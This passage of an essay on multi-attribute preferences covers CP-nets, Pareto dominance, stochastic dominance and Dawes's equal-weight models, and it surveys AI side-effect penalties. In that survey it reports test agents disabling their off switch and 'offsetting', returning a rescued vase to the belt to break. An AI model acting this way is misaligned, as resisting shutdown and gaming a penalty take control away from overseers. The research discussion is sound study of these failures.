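Whether a change is an improvement can also depend on the time span considered. In one of Pihlakas's tests, food regrows more slowly when little is left, and the score counts only food eaten. The hand-written agent, which heads straight for the food, scored 0.64 because eating more early on left it with less to eat overall. The random agent scored 9.04 because it takes a while to find the food, which spreads over the map in the meantime.

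### Directions that depend on other attributes

In the restaurant, more meals are better only if the food is safe to eat. Decision analysts have a name for the condition that rules out such reversals, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 textbook. An attribute is preferentially independent of the others if people rank its levels the same way wherever they hold the other attributes fixed. Write x₁ and x₂ for two levels of the attribute, y₁ and y₂ for two combinations of everything else, and ≽ for "at least as good as". The condition is then

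x₁y₁ ≽ x₂y₁ if and only if x₁y₂ ≽ x₂y₂.

Every attribute with a constant direction meets this condition. A weighted sum also needs constant exchange rates, so directions rest on a weaker assumption.

Philosophers such as Georg Henrik von Wright studied the same idea as preference with "other things equal". Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of telling his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He was comparing tables of similar height, wood and price, not every round table with every square one.

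Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, developed a way to record such statements when they depend on circumstances. A CP-net, or conditional preference network, has a table for each attribute. The table lists the other attributes that affect the preference and gives a ranking for each combination of their values. One of their examples is a dinner with two choices:

- Fish soup is better than vegetable soup, whatever the wine.
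- With fish soup, white wine is better than red.
- With vegetable soup, red wine is better than white.

The direction of improvement for wine depends on the soup, but the three statements still rank all four dinners. The wine rule for fish soup puts fish soup with white wine above fish soup with red. The soup rule puts fish soup with red above vegetable soup with red. The wine rule for vegetable soup puts vegetable soup with red above vegetable soup with white.

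Two attributes with constant signs would have left one pair unranked. Here every pair is ranked because the soup rule also applies when the wine is red. A diner who prefers fish soup even with the wrong wine cares more about the soup than about the match, so what looks like a plain direction contains a trade-off. Boutilier and colleagues find this somewhat surprising, since "other things equal" statements don't usually settle trade-offs. Someone who pictures the soup with white wine may agree that "fish soup is better" without realizing that they have also accepted this trade-off.

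An attribute that depends on k yes-or-no attributes needs a conditional table with 2ᵏ rows. If each of ten attributes depends on two others, people have to fill in 40 rows instead of 10 signs, or 5,120 rows if each depends on all nine others.

The tables are also harder to use. With constant signs, a computer can test whether one option dominates another by checking each attribute once. In a CP-net, one option dominates another if you can get from the worse to the better by changing one attribute at a time, with each change an improvement according to the tables. Finding the best option is still easy if no attributes depend on each other in a circle. For example, you can pick the best soup, then the best wine for it. But comparing two options is NP-hard even then, as *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) notes, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every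 case.

Preferences can depend on each other in a circle. In *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) describe a diner who prefers red wine with meat and white with fish, and also prefers meat with red and fish with white. They prove that testing dominance in CP-nets in general is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it runs. Their proof starts from a planning problem in which a robot has to find a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. They translate the actions into improving changes, so testing whether one option dominates another is as hard as testing whether any plan works.

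Goldsmith and colleagues prove that checking whether the tables are consistent is equally hard. Suppose a diner wants wine that suits the soup but soup that clashes with the wine. Each improvement leads to another until the diner is back at the original dinner, so the tables imply that this dinner is better than itself. Such a cycle cannot arise when the signs are constant.

These results are about the worst case. Ten yes-or-no attributes make only 1,024 options, and a computer can search all the chains between them almost instantly. Boutilier and colleagues also report that in many domains they struggled to think of sensible circular examples. For a short list, filling in the rows probably takes people longer than the search takes the computer.

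### Can a richer description restore constant signs?

Moral philosophers have a more general version of this objection. In "The Additive Fallacy" (1988), Shelly Kagan criticizes the common practice of comparing two cases that differ in only one respect, such as killing and letting die, and concluding how much that respect matters everywhere. This works only if each factor contributes the same amount in every case, as in a sum. Factors might instead multiply, or one might make another irrelevant.

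Kagan's point is a serious problem for fixed weights but a smaller one for directions. If the restaurant's value were meals (in hundreds) times satisfaction, an extra hundred meals would add 5 at a satisfaction of 5 and nothing at a satisfaction of 0. The weight on each quantity changes with the other, but as long as neither is negative, increasing either one never lowers the value.

Jonathan Dancy makes a more damaging claim, that a consideration can be a reason for something in one situation and against it in another. If an object looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the object isn't red. A common moral example is pleasure, which usually makes a situation better but arguably makes it worse when a torturer enjoys inflicting pain. If Dancy is right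 about most of the things people value, few directions of improvement hold in every situation.

The usual reply is that the attribute was badly described. "Pleasure that doesn't come from someone else's suffering" might always be good. If we replace "red or white wine" with "wine that suits the soup" in the dinner example, both attributes always have a positive sign.

This works, but it changes which pairs the directions can rank. Under the original rules, fish soup with red wine ranks above vegetable soup with red wine. Under the new description, the fish dinner has the better soup but the vegetable dinner has the better match, so the directions don't rank either above the other. This is because "other things equal" now requires the same match instead of the same wine. The person who writes the list therefore partly decides which dinners the directions can rank, even if the diner's tastes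 never change.

The richer description can also get very long. If an attribute's sign depends on k yes-or-no circumstances, restoring constant signs may take up to 2ᵏ separate attributes, as many as a CP-net table has rows. In the extreme case, the single attribute "how good the world is overall" is always enough. Its direction is constant by definition, but describing how to measure it amounts to writing a full value specification. The reply therefore works in principle against any example Dancy could offer, but it doesn't show that directions take little work to state. That depends on how many reversals there are and whether the designer anticipates them.

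### Protecting options instead of attributes

Some AI safety researchers have tried to avoid having to list things like vases, sleep and diversity. A designer could instead tell an agent to keep its options open, on the theory that most kinds of damage make something impossible that used to be possible. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a general method because a separate penalty for every possible disruption takes a lot of human input.

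They define the reachability of a state as 1 if the agent can get there immediately, and less the longer it takes, down to 0 if the agent can never get there. An optional setting ignores the time and only asks whether the agent can get there at all. Their "relative reachability" penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with a baseline:

penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0).

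The maximum with zero means that only lost options count. Suppose a room contains two vases, which the agent can break but not repair, and ignore how long it takes to reach a state. All four possible states are reachable while both vases are intact. Breaking one vase leaves two reachable states, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both leaves one, for a penalty of 0.75. An older approach, which penalized the agent only for being unable to return to the baseline, would give the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the second.

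The averaging still contains weights, however, even though nobody chose them. Breaking the first vase adds a penalty of 0.5, and breaking the second adds only 0.25. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the tenth would add about 0.001. The agent has less reason to be careful with each vase it breaks, which most owners would not want. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others, and suggest adding a weight for each state, perhaps learned from human feedback. There are usually far more states than attributes, so this could require more weights than the original problem did.

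Designers also have to decide how strong the penalty should be. A strict ban on lost options would stop an agent from making an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. Krakovna and colleagues multiply the penalty by β, a number that sets the trade-off between the task and everything else, and subtract the result from the reward. A large enough reward then justifies breaking the eggs, but a slightly shorter walk doesn't justify breaking a vase. In their experiments, they tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 in each environment and kept the one that gave the best true performance, which requires being able to measure it.

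Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed a related method. The designer gives the agent extra reward functions that it doesn't pursue, and penalises each action by how much it changes the agent's ability to earn each of those rewards. They were surprised to find that even randomly generated functions led to cautious but effective behaviour. One possible explanation is that drastic actions, such as wrecking a machine, affect the agent's ability to do many different things. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents this as avoiding side effects without specifying what counts as one. The result with random functions is the strongest evidence that a designer can do without a list. However, it comes from small simulated worlds where the set of possible states was already given, and a random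 reward function can't protect a difference that the description of the state leaves out.

Unlike relative reachability, attainable utility preservation penalizes gains as well as losses. The difference matters in a test where someone switches the agent off before it reaches its goal, unless it disables the off switch. Once switched off, the agent can do very little, so disabling the switch gives it more options than doing nothing would. With inaction as the baseline, the agent disabled the switch when only decreases were penalized. When Krakovna and colleagues penalized changes in both directions, it left the switch alone.

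The agent's own options are another attribute without a constant sign, since having more of them is good when it comes from leaving a vase intact but bad when it comes from making the agent impossible to turn off. Penalizing all change avoids choosing a sign, but, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, it also discourages desirable changes. In later work, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalizes only negative changes, while *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defends penalizing changes in both directions. The 2026 paper lists other limitations of the original method, including that it offers no principled way to choose the strength of the penalty and no guarantee about how often an agent will break the rules.

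### Compared with what?

Every version of this idea needs a baseline, and so does a one-sided rule on named attributes. The starting state fails as a baseline when the world changes by itself, as in the sushi restaurant. An obvious alternative is the inaction baseline, which is how the world would be now if the agent had never done anything. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

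The inaction baseline creates a different problem. Krakovna and colleagues built an environment where a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break at the end. The agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. With several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which the paper calls "offsetting".

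The stepwise inaction baseline avoids offsetting by comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase intact, so the agent has no reason to undo the rescue. But a step-by-step comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. To catch such effects, the agent has to simulate the future with and without its latest action and compare the two. Krakovna and colleagues found that this baseline, combined with either relative reachability or attainable utility, performed well in the sushi, vase and box-pushing tests.

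It still depends on what "doing nothing" means. If an agent is driving along a winding road and does nothing, the car crashes. Spilling coffee in the car is no loss compared with a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for it. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but someone has to know about driving to suggest it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes another candidate from a 2021 blog post by Kosoy, the expected performance of an agent that always hands control to a human. With that baseline, the car presumably wouldn't crash. But the baseline is a level of performance, so using it requires a way to measure how well things are going.

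### From gridworlds to language-model agents

These measures were hard to use outside small simulations. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that the measures need an observable state, which an agent in the open world doesn't have. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers studying language-model agents have mostly tested finished models for side effects instead of penalizing them during training.

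*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on language-model agents that do each other favours, some of which harm a team that isn't there to object. Penalizing the harmful favours cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of all favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the gain in safety came from helping less. The experimenters had already decided whose losses counted as harm, so they tested a penalty on a named attribute, not the protection of options in general.

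Other researchers classify actions by whether anyone can undo them, which also requires a list. *POLAR* (2026) scores how reversible an agent's action is using an ontology, a structured catalogue of types of things and the relations between them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) has a category for "compensable" actions. Nobody can reverse these exactly, but someone can make up for them well enough to leave the world in an acceptable state, and deciding what is acceptable requires a value judgment.

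Even actions that look harmless can prevent an agent from doing something later. Evaluations of agents usually treat reading a file or a message as a wasted step at worst. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents on "trap reads", where merely looking at something prevents the agent from making a change it will need to make later, and nothing else it does in the task can undo this. An agent can avoid a trap read only if it knows in advance what looking will do.

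## How often does direction alone settle a choice?

Even if a designer has a complete list of attributes with constant directions, the directions settle a choice only when one option dominates the other. Dominance is rare with more than a few attributes, unless the attributes tend to rise and fall together.

### Why dominance is the only safe test

A change is an improvement under every strictly increasing value function exactly when the new state dominates the old one.

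Suppose first that the new state dominates the old one. We can then get from the old to the new by only raising attributes, one at a time. Each step raises the value of every strictly increasing function, so the whole change does too.

Now suppose that something changed but the new state does not dominate the old one. Then at least one attribute fell, by some amount L. Let G be the sum of all the gains on the other attributes. If the attribute that fell has any weight above G/L and every other attribute has a weight of 1, the weighted sum goes down, because the loss outweighs all the gains combined. This sum is strictly increasing in each attribute, so it fits everything the designer knows, and under it the change does harm.

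For example, suppose the restaurant gains 3 points of satisfaction but serves one fewer meal. With meals counted in hundreds, L is 0.01 and G is 3, so any weight on meals above 300 makes the change a loss. A weight that high means one meal is worth more than 3 points of satisfaction. No reasonable owner would believe that, but an owner who has said only that more meals and more satisfaction are both better hasn't ruled it out.

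*Stochastic Skylines* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2012) describes a version of this equivalence as well known among database researchers, who call the set of undominated options the "skyline". The equivalence means that directional knowledge alone can safely be used only to accept changes that dominate the current state and to refuse changes that the current state dominates.

The second half of the proof used only weighted sums, so a designer who also knows that value is linear can't settle any more pairs of options. This is a little surprising, because linearity rules out most of the possible rankings of yes-or-no bundles. It does so by making the ranking of some pairs constrain the ranking of others, but each undominated pair, taken alone, could still be ranked either way.

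### Random options

How often one option dominates another depends on how the options arise. In the simplest case, the two options are random and each of their d attributes is equally likely to favour either one, independently of the other attributes. The first option is better on all d attributes with probability 2^(−d), and so is the second, so one dominates the other with probability 2^(1−d). The same formula appears in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021). The probability is 1/2 for two attributes, 1/4 for three and 1/512 for ten.

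The shape of the attributes' distributions doesn't affect how often one option dominates another, as long as ties are negligible. Bhattacharjee, Ilienko and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Gaussian to stable and back* that stretching or squeezing an attribute's scale doesn't change which option is ahead on it, and dominance depends only on which option is ahead on each attribute.

Designers often have more than two options, and dominance is more useful then, because an option drops out as soon as any one of the others dominates it. The statisticians Ole Barndorff-Nielsen and Milton Sobel began the study of how many random options survive in the 1960s, and Jon Bentley and colleagues took it up in the 1970s to analyse algorithms. Godfrey, Shipley and Gryz (2005), in *Maximal Vector Computation in Large Data Sets*, give the expected number as a recurrence. Write E(d, n) for the expected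 number of undominated options among n options with d attributes. Then E(1, n) = 1, since only the best option survives when there is one attribute, and

E(d, n) = E(d−1, 1)/1 + E(d−1, 2)/2 + … + E(d−1, n)/n.

The proof ranks the options from best to worst on the first attribute. Only the options ranked above the k-th could dominate it, and they already beat it on the first attribute, so it is undominated exactly when none of them also beats it on all the other d − 1 attributes. Among the first k options, the expected number undominated on those other attributes is E(d−1, k). The k-th is as likely as any of the others to be one of these, so its chance of being undominated is E(d−1, k)/k. Adding up these chances for all the options gives the formula.

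With two attributes and 1,000 options, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000, or about 7.5. Repeating the calculation up to ten attributes gives:

| Attributes | Pairs that directions settle | Undominated out of 1,000 | Undominated out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 7.5 | 14 |
| 3 | 25% | 28.8 | 104 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 76.5 | 509 |
| 5 | 6.3% | 157 | 1,880 |
| 7 | 1.6% | 401 | 14,087 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 765 | about 103,000 |

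With two or three attributes, directions alone rule out most options. A restaurant owner comparing a thousand random plans on two attributes would have seven or eight left to consider. With ten attributes, directions settle only about 976 of the 499,500 pairs of plans. Those comparisons eliminate 235 plans, leaving the owner with 765.

A larger pool helps if the number of attributes stays the same. With ten attributes, the share of options that survive falls from 77% to 10% as the pool grows from a thousand to a million. But the pool has to grow very fast to offset extra attributes. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, prove that dominated options disappear once d is well above 2·log₂ n. That threshold is about 20 attributes for a thousand options and 40 for a million, so doubling the number of options offsets only two more attributes. With 20 attributes and 1,000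 options, direction alone settles an expected 0.95 of the 499,500 pairs.

All these figures assume that ties are rare. When many options share the same values, fewer of them remain undominated, as Godfrey and colleagues note. If ten attributes are each simply present or absent with equal probability, one of two random options dominates the other 11% of the time instead of 0.2%. Rounding every attribute to "good" or "bad" would create more ties, but it hides small losses, so an option that dominates after rounding may not really dominate.

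### When attributes rise and fall together

Real attributes are often not independent. A well-run kitchen, for example, might both serve more meals and satisfy more customers. *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* (Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo, 2020) quotes a formula by the statistician William Sheppard that gives the exact effect for two attributes. If the differences between two options on those attributes follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, one option dominates the other with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. A correlation of 0.5 raises the probability from 1/2 under independence to 2/3, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 1/3.

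Correlation has a much larger effect when there are more attributes. If every pair of differences has a correlation of 0.5, we can write each difference as its own part minus a shared part, where all the parts are independent and have the same distribution. With d attributes, the first option is better on every attribute only if the shared part is the smallest of the d + 1 parts, which has probability 1/(d + 1). The same is true of the second option, so one option dominates the other with probability 2/(d + 1). For ten attributes that is 18%, about 93 times the probability for independent attributes.

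Weaker correlations also make dominance more likely. Pinasco and colleagues prove that if the differences between two options all have the same positive correlation ρ with one another, the chance of one option winning on all d attributes shrinks roughly as d^(1−1/ρ), apart from logarithmic factors. When ρ = 0.25 and d is large, doubling the number of attributes makes dominance about eight times rarer, the same effect as adding just three attributes when they are independent.

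Attributes can also conflict. For example, hotels in good locations tend to be expensive. Shang and Kitsuregawa (2013) use this example in *Skyline Operator on Anti-correlated Distributions* to argue that figures based on independence are misleading for much real data. In their model, the attributes of every option must add up to nearly the same total, and a number c sets how much the totals may differ. With the loosest setting they allow (c = 1), their formulas give about 55 undominated options out of 1,000 for two attributes, 242 for three and 496 for four, compared with 7.5, 28.8 and 76.5 for independent attributes. With c = 0, every option has the same total, so an option that is better on one attribute must be worse on another, and all 1,000 remain undominated.

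A fixed budget like the recommender's has the same effect once it is used up. Past choices probably do too. A restaurant soon drops a dish that costs more than another and tastes worse, so the options left to choose from are likely to have conflicting attributes. Finding out how often dominance occurs in practice therefore requires data, since the formula for independent attributes doesn't cover these cases.

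### Searching for dominating changes

Random draws also understate what an optimizer can do, since it can keep searching until it finds a change that dominates. Suppose a random alternative has an even chance of beating the current state on each of ten independent attributes. It then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of beating it on all ten, and an optimizer that examines 5,000 random alternatives has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that does. Finding one gets harder as the current state improves. If the current state is already better than 90% of alternatives on every attribute, only one alternative in ten billion dominates it.

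An optimizer can also combine changes that fail the test separately. Suppose cheaper ingredients add 100 meals but lower satisfaction by one point, while hiring more waiters raises satisfaction by two points but leaves money for 40 fewer meals. The directions alone don't settle whether either change is an improvement. If the effects simply add up, doing both adds 60 meals and one point of satisfaction. The package dominates the current state, but a designer who judges each part separately will miss it.

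An optimizer that can predict how its actions affect the attributes doesn't need to draw at random. If it can make small adjustments freely and their effects are smooth, Gordan's theorem, a result in linear algebra, implies that some small adjustment raises every attribute at once unless the attributes' gradients cancel out. They cancel out when some weighted sum of them is zero, with no weight negative and not all weights zero. The recommender, for example, starts with slack in its budget and can raise all four attributes by about 0.58. That uses up the budget, and no feasible state dominates the new one.

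Correlation between the objectives also affects these searches. *Pareto Local Optima of Multiobjective NK-Landscapes with Correlated Objectives* (2012) counts the points on artificial test problems that no neighbouring point dominates. A search that accepts only dominating steps would stop at any of these points. In one setting with two objectives, there were on average 82,093 such points when the correlation was −0.9 and 672 when it was 0.9. With many objectives and a negative correlation, the search would stop at almost every point. *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization* (2026), which studies similar problems, finds that the number of Pareto-optimal solutions also falls as the correlation rises.

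### A cone that widens as weights are learned

On a graph with meals on the horizontal axis and satisfaction on the vertical axis, the restaurant's current state is a point, and each possible change is an arrow from that point. If the owner knows only that more of each is better, the arrows sure to be improvements are those pointing up, right or anywhere in between, a range of 90 degrees. Arrows in the opposite 90 degrees are sure to make things worse. The owner can't tell whether changes in the remaining 180 degrees are improvements.

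If the owner knows the exact weights, value stays the same along a line through the point. Every arrow on one side of that line is an improvement, so the cone widens to a half-plane of 180 degrees. Partial knowledge gives a cone of intermediate width. If the owner knows only that a hundred meals are worth between half a point and two points of satisfaction, the cone is about 143 degrees. An arrow lies in this cone if it is an improvement under both extreme weights, because it is then also an improvement under every weight between them.

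The same picture works with more attributes, but the starting cone is much narrower. If all directions of change are equally likely, the starting cone for d attributes contains 1/2^d of the arrows, while the cone for fully known weights always contains half. With ten attributes, the cone has to grow to 512 times its starting size before the weights are fully known.

Much of that widening comes from rough knowledge. Suppose the owner can say only that a hundred meals matter more than a point of satisfaction. Plans P and Q differ by exactly those amounts, so P is better. The cone widens from 90 to 135 degrees, and the share of settled pairs rises from a half to three quarters.

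A longer ranking works similarly. Suppose the recommender's designers rank well-being first, then diversity, engagement and revenue. They agree that a unit of each matters at least as much as a unit of the next, but don't know how much more. A proposed change adds 2 to well-being, takes 1 from diversity, adds 1 to engagement and takes 1.5 from revenue. The directions alone don't settle whether this is an improvement, because some attributes get better and others get worse. With the ranking, the designers can add up the changes in order of importance, which gives running totals of 2, 1, 2 and 0.5. The total never drops below zero, so gains on attributes that matter at least as much cover every loss, and the change isn't a loss under any weights that fit the ranking. If the total had dropped below zero at any point, some weights that fit the ranking would have made the change a loss.

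With independent differences that are symmetric and follow the same distribution on every attribute, a classical result about random walks gives the chance that all d running totals are positive as C(2d, d)/4^d, where C(2d, d) is the number of ways to choose d things out of 2d. Doubling that to count both options gives the share of pairs settled:

| Attributes | Directions only | Directions and a ranking of the weights |
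|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 25% | 63% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 35% |

For ten attributes, knowing the direction of improvement on each and how their weights rank settles 180 times as many pairs of options as knowing the directions alone. There are 10! ways to rank ten weights, so specifying a ranking takes about 22 bits, roughly a third of the 60 bits needed to specify the weights at 1% precision.

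Unlike the signs, the ranking depends on the units. A hundred meals might matter more than a point of satisfaction when ten meals don't, so people have to think about the size of each attribute's unit as well as its importance. The ranking also leaves open the possibility that the most important attribute outweighs all the others. If well-being falls by 0.1 and the other three attributes rise by 5, the running total starts below zero and the designers can't settle the choice. Still, going from signs to a ranking seems well worth the effort.

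### When outcomes are uncertain

Every option so far has had a known result, but directions are also enough to settle some choices with uncertain results. The usual approach to uncertainty is to give each outcome a number called its utility and choose the option with the highest average utility, known as expected utility. This normally requires cardinal information, meaning the sizes of the gaps between utilities, because they determine which risks are worth taking.

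Suppose that, on satisfaction alone, a new menu is equally likely to score 5 or 7, and the old one is equally likely to score 4 or 6. The new menu could score 5 on a night when the old one would have scored 6. But whatever level the owner picks, the new menu is at least as likely to reach it. For instance, it has a 100% chance of scoring at least 5, compared with 50% for the old menu. This is called first-order stochastic dominance, and it holds exactly when the new menu's expected utility is at least as high as the old one's under every increasing utility function.

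This is because we can build any increasing utility function out of upward steps, each of which adds some utility once satisfaction reaches a certain level. The expected utility from a step is its height times the chance of reaching that level. If the new menu is at least as likely as the old one to reach every level, its expected utility is at least as high on each step, and therefore in total. Conversely, if the old menu were more likely to reach some level, an owner who cared almost entirely about reaching that level would prefer the old menu.

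Direction alone leaves many risky choices unsettled. For example, one menu always scores 6 for satisfaction, and another scores 4 or 9 with equal probability. The second has a higher average, but knowing that more satisfaction is better doesn't rank the two, because it doesn't determine how much risk to accept.

With several attributes, a tiny probability can be enough to prevent a verdict. Zhang and colleagues describe a coach who compares three high jumpers on height, in bands from 1 (close to the world record) to 5 (poor), and on failed attempts, where fewer is better. Each athlete's record looks like this:

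- Athlete A is equally likely to jump in band 4 with one failure or in band 2 with three.
- Athlete B is equally likely to jump in band 5 with two failures or in band 3 with four.
- Athlete C jumps in band 4 with three failures 99% of the time, and in band 1 with five failures 1% of the time.

Every coach should prefer A to B, because each possible result of B can be matched with an equally likely result of A that is better on both counts. Most coaches would presumably also prefer A to C. But a coach who cares only about breaking the world record would choose C for that 1% chance, so knowing the directions isn't enough to rank A and C.

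In general, one option stochastically dominates another if we can pair up their results in this way, matching each portion of the second's probability with an equal portion of the first's that leads to an outcome at least as good. Zhang and colleagues show that a computer can check this in polynomial time, even with many attributes. They also find that about as many options remain undominated as when outcomes are certain, so uncertainty doesn't necessarily make directions less useful.

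Assuming linearity does help with risky choices, though it added nothing when outcomes were certain. Suppose one plan is certain to give 4 hundred meals and a satisfaction of 4, and another is a coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10). The coin flip averages 5 on both attributes, so every weighted sum with positive weights favours it. If value is instead hundreds of meals times satisfaction, the certain plan is worth 16 and the coin flip is worth 0.

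In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a theorem that covers all these cases. It applies to someone who compares lotteries over outcomes but may leave some pairs unranked. The theorem assumes that the person's preferences are transitive and continuous, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never changes how the two compare. If so, there is a set of utility functions such that the person finds one lottery at least as good as a second exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second.

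Such a person chooses one option over another only when every utility function consistent with what they know ranks it higher. If they know only the directions, every increasing function is included. If their preferences are complete, only one function remains, as in the standard theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Learning about weights or attitudes to risk rules out functions, which can settle more choices but never reverses a choice already settled. For example, if only 2m + s and m + 2s remain, the person still can't choose between plans P and Q, but would now choose a coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) over a guaranteed (4, 4).

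## When do directions without weights do almost as well as the weights?

In 1772, the chemist Joseph Priestley asked Benjamin Franklin for advice on a career decision. Franklin replied with a method that *Iterative Policy-Space Expansion in Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtenberg and Şimşek, 2019) takes as a model for machine learning. You divide a sheet of paper into two columns, for and against, and write down reasons as they occur to you. Then you estimate how much each reason weighs, strike out groups that balance, and decide by what is left. For example, if two reasons against seem equal to three in favour, you strike out all five.

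Sorting reasons into columns requires only their directions, but striking them out also requires very rough weights. Someone could instead count the entries in each column, which gives every reason the same weight. Counting therefore still uses weights, but nobody has to elicit them, and unlike dominance, it ranks every pair of options except ties. In many of the tasks that psychologists have tested, equal weights also work about as well as the best weights anyone could find.

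### Equal weights with the right signs

Around 1970, the psychologist Robyn Dawes was studying a technique called bootstrapping, in which an analyst fits a weighted sum to an expert's judgments and then uses the formula in place of the expert. The formula usually predicted better than the expert. Dawes thought this was because it kept the expert's valid principles but wasn't affected by headaches, fatigue or boredom.

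In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) describes testing this idea by having a research assistant pick weights at random. Each weight was the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution, so the weights had the right signs but arbitrary sizes. The assistant built 10,000 such formulas for each data set. On average, they did about as well as the formulas fitted to experts, and formulas with equal weights did better than both.

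Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives the results for five tasks, which Dawes had published with Bernard Corrigan in 1974. The numbers are correlations between predictions and actual outcomes:

| Task | Human judges | Formula fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
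| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

In the first task, 29 clinical psychologists used 11 personality-test scores to predict the later diagnoses of 861 patients. In the next two, 80 students in Illinois and 41 in Oregon predicted the first-year grades of the same 90 graduate students from ten variables. The fourth task was to predict faculty ratings of graduate students at Oregon from test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. In the last task, people estimated the values of ellipses. The experimenters had set these values with a formula that multiplied size, elongation and greyness in pairs.

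Equal weights beat the judges every time. They also beat regression, the standard method for finding the best weights, in three of the four tasks where the two were compared. Regression did worse in those three because it had too few cases and partly fitted noise. Dawes estimates that it needs 15 or 20 cases per variable to overtake equal weights, and the student data had nine. In the fourth task, which had 78 patients per variable, regression clearly won. Weights can therefore matter, but estimating them from too little data can give worse predictions than leaving them equal.

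Besides the signs, Dawes needed a common scale for the variables before adding them up. He divided each one by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies. This sets an exchange rate between the variables that comes from the data instead of from anyone's values. If all the applicants have similar grades, a tiny difference in grades counts for a lot, much as a $200 difference in price counted for too much in the earlier car purchase.

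Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing variables and judging whether each one predicts a better or worse outcome, but bad at combining them. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the coded features did predict survival when Einhorn combined them by regression.

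Equal weights can be used even when there is no outcome data to fit a regression to. An admissions committee would like to select students for what Dawes calls "professional self-actualization". Nobody can define this precisely, and it wouldn't be measurable for twenty years, but the committee still knows that intelligence and past accomplishment probably help. AI designers are in a similar position, since no data set records how good the world was under different policies.

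Dawes's main example of a social choice is from Denver, where in 1974 the police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one. Civil liberties groups objected that it caused worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what mattered, and they named stopping a person from firing back, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones, and the city council accepted the bullet with the highest score.

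That bullet was better than the standard one on all three attributes, so directions alone were enough to justify the switch. But Dawes mentions in a footnote that eight bullets were on the Pareto frontier. Equal weights picked one of the eight, and different weights might have picked another. The ratings greatly reduced the policymakers' disagreement but didn't remove it.

### Why the sizes often matter so little

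Suppose the true value of an option is 2x + y, and someone ranks options by x + y instead. We can split the true value into two parts:

2x + y = 1.5(x + y) + 0.5(x − y).

Equal weights capture the x + y part exactly and miss the x − y part. If x and y vary by the same amount and are uncorrelated, then x + y and x − y also vary by the same amount. The coefficient on x + y is three times the one on x − y, so the x + y part accounts for 90% of the variance in value. The correlation between the two rankings' scores is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95.

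With d uncorrelated attributes on the same scale, the correlation between the equal-weight score and the true value is

(sum of the weights) / √(d × sum of the squared weights).

For ten attributes whose weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation is about 0.87. If the attributes also follow normal distributions, someone who uses equal weights to pick the best option from a random pool gets, on average, 87% as much improvement over a random pick as someone who uses the true weights, whatever the size of the pool. The 10 bits in the signs are therefore enough for 87% of the gain, and the 60 bits in the weights add the other 13%.

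If ten attributes have equal weights but the designer reverses one sign, the correlation drops to 0.80, which is worse than having every sign right and not knowing the sizes. Equal weights also fail when one attribute matters far more than the rest. If one attribute has a true weight of 10 and the other nine have weights of 1, the correlation is only 0.58. Someone who chose a bridge design by giving safety the same weight as each of nine minor conveniences would have roughly this problem.

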